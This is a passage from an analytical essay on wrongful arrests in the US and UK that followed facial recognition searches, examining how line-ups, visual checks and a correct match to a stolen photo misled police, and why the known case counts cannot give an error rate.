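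The well-known "85% match" comes from Richardson's wife. In Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*, she says officers gave her this figure as the reason for the charge. The outlet cites a police report only for the fact that investigators used facial recognition. The 85% is not a probability, and these accounts don't show whether the deputy treated it as one or what he saw on the screen.

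Time cards showed that Richardson was at work in Charlotte when the seller was in Jacksonville. Police and prosecutors did not accept his lawyer's evidence at first, according to Atlanta Black Star's *I Lost Everything* (2026). He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and about 50 more in Jacksonville, and says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children. The charges were dismissed in May 2026, according to the ACLU's complaint for Dillon.

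The sheriff's office disputes that the case was an AI misidentification. In a statement to reporters, it called facial recognition "just one tool in a large toolbox" and said it was wrong to assume that the technology was the deciding factor in the arrest. The office said that the software suggested a possible suspect and that two people then identified him separately. The State Attorney's Office considered those identifications enough for probable cause.

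This defence leaves out how police found the suspect. The invented line-up rates used earlier assume that witnesses pick a look-alike from a search far more often than an ordinary innocent suspect. At those rates, two separate picks would raise a 5% chance of guilt to about 84% if police had found the suspect in some other way, but only to about 8% if they had found him through a search. The brothers may each have answered honestly and carefully and still have been fooled by the same resemblance.

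The line-up may have had other faults. Richardson says the other men looked nothing like him, which would make him stand out even more. The sheriff's office says the line-up included "other potential suspects". If it means this literally, that is another weakness, because a line-up tests a witness only if everyone but the suspect is known to be innocent.

### Visual checks without a line-up

In some cases police only looked at the photographs. The longest account of such a case is the Washington Post's report on Kimberlee Williams, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *That wasn't me*. In December 2019 a woman used forged cheques to withdraw about $17,000 from a bank in Maryland. A bank investigator posted her picture on CrimeDex, a website where police and company investigators share information. Somebody replied that facial recognition software had returned Williams, who lived in Oklahoma,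 as a possible match. It is unclear who ran the search, which system they used or what score the match received.

The bank investigator told police in Montgomery County about the facial recognition software. About a week later, he wrote to police in two neighbouring counties that a woman in their cases "was recognized" as Williams, but did not mention the software. All three forces charged her after comparing photographs. Two also cited her old convictions for cheque fraud in Oklahoma. None of their reports records a check on where she had been or whether she had a connection to Maryland. Montgomery County's detective left the facial recognition search out of his application for charges, although his force knew about it.

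Three police forces concluded that Williams was the woman in the pictures, but their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed because all three started from the same anonymous tip. Each then checked whether she looked like the woman, although software had probably selected her for that resemblance. Williams told officers that she had never been to Maryland before they brought her there. One replied that it was "very obvious" that she was the woman in the pictures. She spent six months in jail before the charges ended.

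Montgomery and Prince George's counties did not respond to the Post about her case. Anne Arundel County said that it "independently investigates and corroborates" outside tips before applying for charges, and that a judicial officer reviews the applications. But none of the three applications seems to have disclosed where the name came from, so a judicial officer would have had little chance of catching the mistake.

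Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, had a similar experience. According to a Grand Forks Herald report cited by the Post, police in Fargo, North Dakota, used facial recognition to identify her as a suspect in a bank fraud. She said she had never been there, and she spent about six months in jail before the charges ended. Fargo police say that they "conducted additional investigative steps independent of AI" before seeking charges. Those steps added little if officers only looked at her photograph again. If they checked bank or telephone records, the case is more troubling than the others here, because independent evidence would also have wrongly pointed to her.

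In Britain, Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton in January 2026 on suspicion of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error* reports that he spent nearly ten hours in custody. The force defended the arrest by saying that officers had made their own visual assessment after the software found a match.

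Choudhury says the suspect looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin, a bigger nose, smaller lips and no beard. A beard can grow and lighting can change skin tone, but a careful reviewer should at least have had to explain the nose and lips. The differences may have been less clear to the officers, though. Police had his photograph from an earlier mistaken arrest in 2021, when he was about five years younger, and they may have compared the suspect with that.

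A visual check of a face search result is better than none, but it is the weakest kind of second opinion, especially when the officers know the software has already found a match.

### A correct match to the wrong man

In another Jacksonville case, the software may have worked correctly. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) first reported the arrest of a 38-year-old father, called "Nick" in an October follow-up, in September 2026. Someone on the dating app Skout had tried to arrange a meeting with an undercover officer he thought was a 13-year-old girl, and had sent two photographs that appeared to be of himself. Police searched for the face and found Nick, who was in fact the man in the photographs.

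The man behind the account had taken them from Nick's Facebook page, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. It reports that the sheriff's office arrested Nick based solely on the match. After he posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his two children, one of them a baby.

The search could identify the face in the photographs, but police needed to know who had sent them. A man who contacts children online has an obvious reason to use someone else's face. If half of such men do, there is only a 50% chance that the person pictured is the offender, even when the match is certainly correct. A better algorithm, a well-calibrated likelihood ratio and two expert examiners would all have confirmed the match, and could easily have made the police more confident in a false conclusion. Records of who controlled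 the account would have been much more useful.

The lead deputy declined to discuss the case. In *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops*, Webster-Bass (2026) asked why prosecutors had not put the deputy on the Brady List, their list of officers whose testimony may not be credible. A spokesman replied that the list is generally for dishonesty or an arrest, "not for mistakes". Webster-Bass found no dishonesty by the deputy. The policy seems fair to an honest officer, but it means that a defence lawyer in her next case could not learn about this mistake from the list. The Pinellas sheriff's office, whose database the Jacksonville police had searched, attributes such failures to "a people problem".

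### What might have stopped each arrest

No court or experiment has tested whether a particular safeguard would have prevented any of these arrests, so the table's entries are inferences from the facts above.

| Case | Better display | Better training | Procedural bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | Unlikely, since the report already had a prominent warning | Possibly, if the detective had learned that someone who only watched the footage cannot corroborate it | Probably, by forbidding the line-up |
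| Robert Dillon | Possibly, if the email had listed other candidates and the poor image quality in place of "93% match" | Possibly, if the investigator had looked for evidence against the match | Probably, by forbidding the line-up or requiring disclosure of the contrary evidence |
| Jalil Richardson | Unclear, because only his wife's account gives the score | Possibly, if deputies had asked about his whereabouts first | Probably, because the two known identifications both came from line-ups |
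| Kimberlee Williams | Unlikely, since police received a name by email | Possibly, if officers had asked how the bank got the name | Probably, if the rule had not let old convictions count as corroboration |
| Angela Lipps | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on what Fargo's extra steps were |
| Alvi Choudhury | Possibly, with a warning about errors on Asian faces | Doubtful if it taught only face comparison, since officers had already compared the faces | Probably, if a visual check did not count as corroboration |
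| "Nick" | No, because the match was correct | Possibly, if deputies had asked who controlled the account | Probably, by requiring evidence that linked him to it |

The procedural bar, which requires strong independent evidence, does best, but the selection of cases favours it. Everyone arrested was innocent, and strong independent evidence against an innocent person is rare, so the bar would look good in almost any list of wrongful arrests. The list includes no guilty suspects, so it cannot show how often the bar would have protected them from arrest.

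Better displays do little to prevent wrongful arrests, partly because the person who decided on the arrest often never saw the display. The investigator in Dillon's case and the Montgomery County detective worked from emails. An accurate display would have helped them only if the sender had included what it showed.

The ACLU of Maryland argues that in most of the known American cases of wrongful arrest, police received a warning and made the arrest anyway. These cases don't include any arrests that a warning prevented.

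### How many cases are known

The ACLU counted at least 15 wrongful arrests in the United States by the summer of 2026 in which police had relied on an incorrect facial recognition result. The organisation represents some of the people arrested and campaigns against the technology, so it has an interest in the total, but it gives the people's names and most of the dates, so others can check them. It says that in more than half of the 15 cases, a witness wrongly picked the candidate from a photo line-up. Such line-ups led to every known wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a facial recognition search, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*.

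Even this total depends on who is counted. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail* reports that the ACLU has counted at least 15 people arrested since 2019. But the complaint for Dillon names only 14 people besides Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville officers arrested in 2015 over a $50 sale of crack cocaine. The software reported low confidence in the match, yet an analyst sent officers Lynch's photograph and criminal history. Lynch maintains that the match was false, but he could not get the records he needed to challenge it. Nick counts as an innocent person arrested after a search, but not as a case of an incorrect result.

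In January 2025, The Washington Post counted eight wrongful arrests, which its reporters said were probably a small sample. Police did not check alibis in six of the cases, failed to collect key evidence in five, ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three and ignored contradictory evidence in two, according to *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025). Seven of the eight people were Black.

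The rise from eight to 15 in about a year and a half does not mean that wrongful arrests became more common. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in 2021, but the press did not report the case until April 2026. The complaint gives the months of arrest and first report for 12 people. Half of these cases took between 11 months and almost five years to become public, so reporters have probably not yet found many of the arrests from 2025 and 2026.

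### What case reports leave out

These 15 cases don't establish an error rate, because nobody knows how many arrests in the United States follow a facial recognition search. If there had been 15,000 such arrests and these were the only wrongful ones, the rate would be 0.1%. If there had been 1,500 and the press had found only a fifth of the wrongful ones, it would be 5%.

The Post asked police departments for records, according to Biometric Update. Of 75 departments that use the technology, 40 shared records of cases that led to arrests, and 23 departments' records were detailed enough to assess. Fifteen of those 23 had arrested people without independent evidence. This shows that the practice was common among departments that kept and released detailed records. It does not give an error rate, because each department counts once however many such arrests it made, and many of the people arrested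 may have been guilty.

Wrongful arrests are also more likely to become public when innocence is easy to prove. Richardson had time cards, and Dillon lived at the other end of the state. Someone who lives near the crime scene, was home alone and has a record for similar offences may never persuade anyone that the software was wrong. He may plead guilty to get out of jail sooner. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent arrests far from the scene and make the errors look easier to catch than they usually are.

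Case reports seldom preserve what the reviewer saw. *Expert Report of Perry Tarrant* (2024), written for Robert Williams's lawyers, lists unusually complete material, including the search image, the lead report and the six line-up photographs. In Dillon's case, the "93% match" appears in the investigator's notes and the warrant application. Press accounts can distort such details further. Atlanta Black Star mislabelled Richardson's 85% as the "accuracy" of the match, and Biometric Update apparently wrongly placed the Fargo case in Minnesota. To find out whether a display misled a reviewer, investigators would need the candidate list, the scores and the screen layout from the day of the search. A police force could save these automatically.
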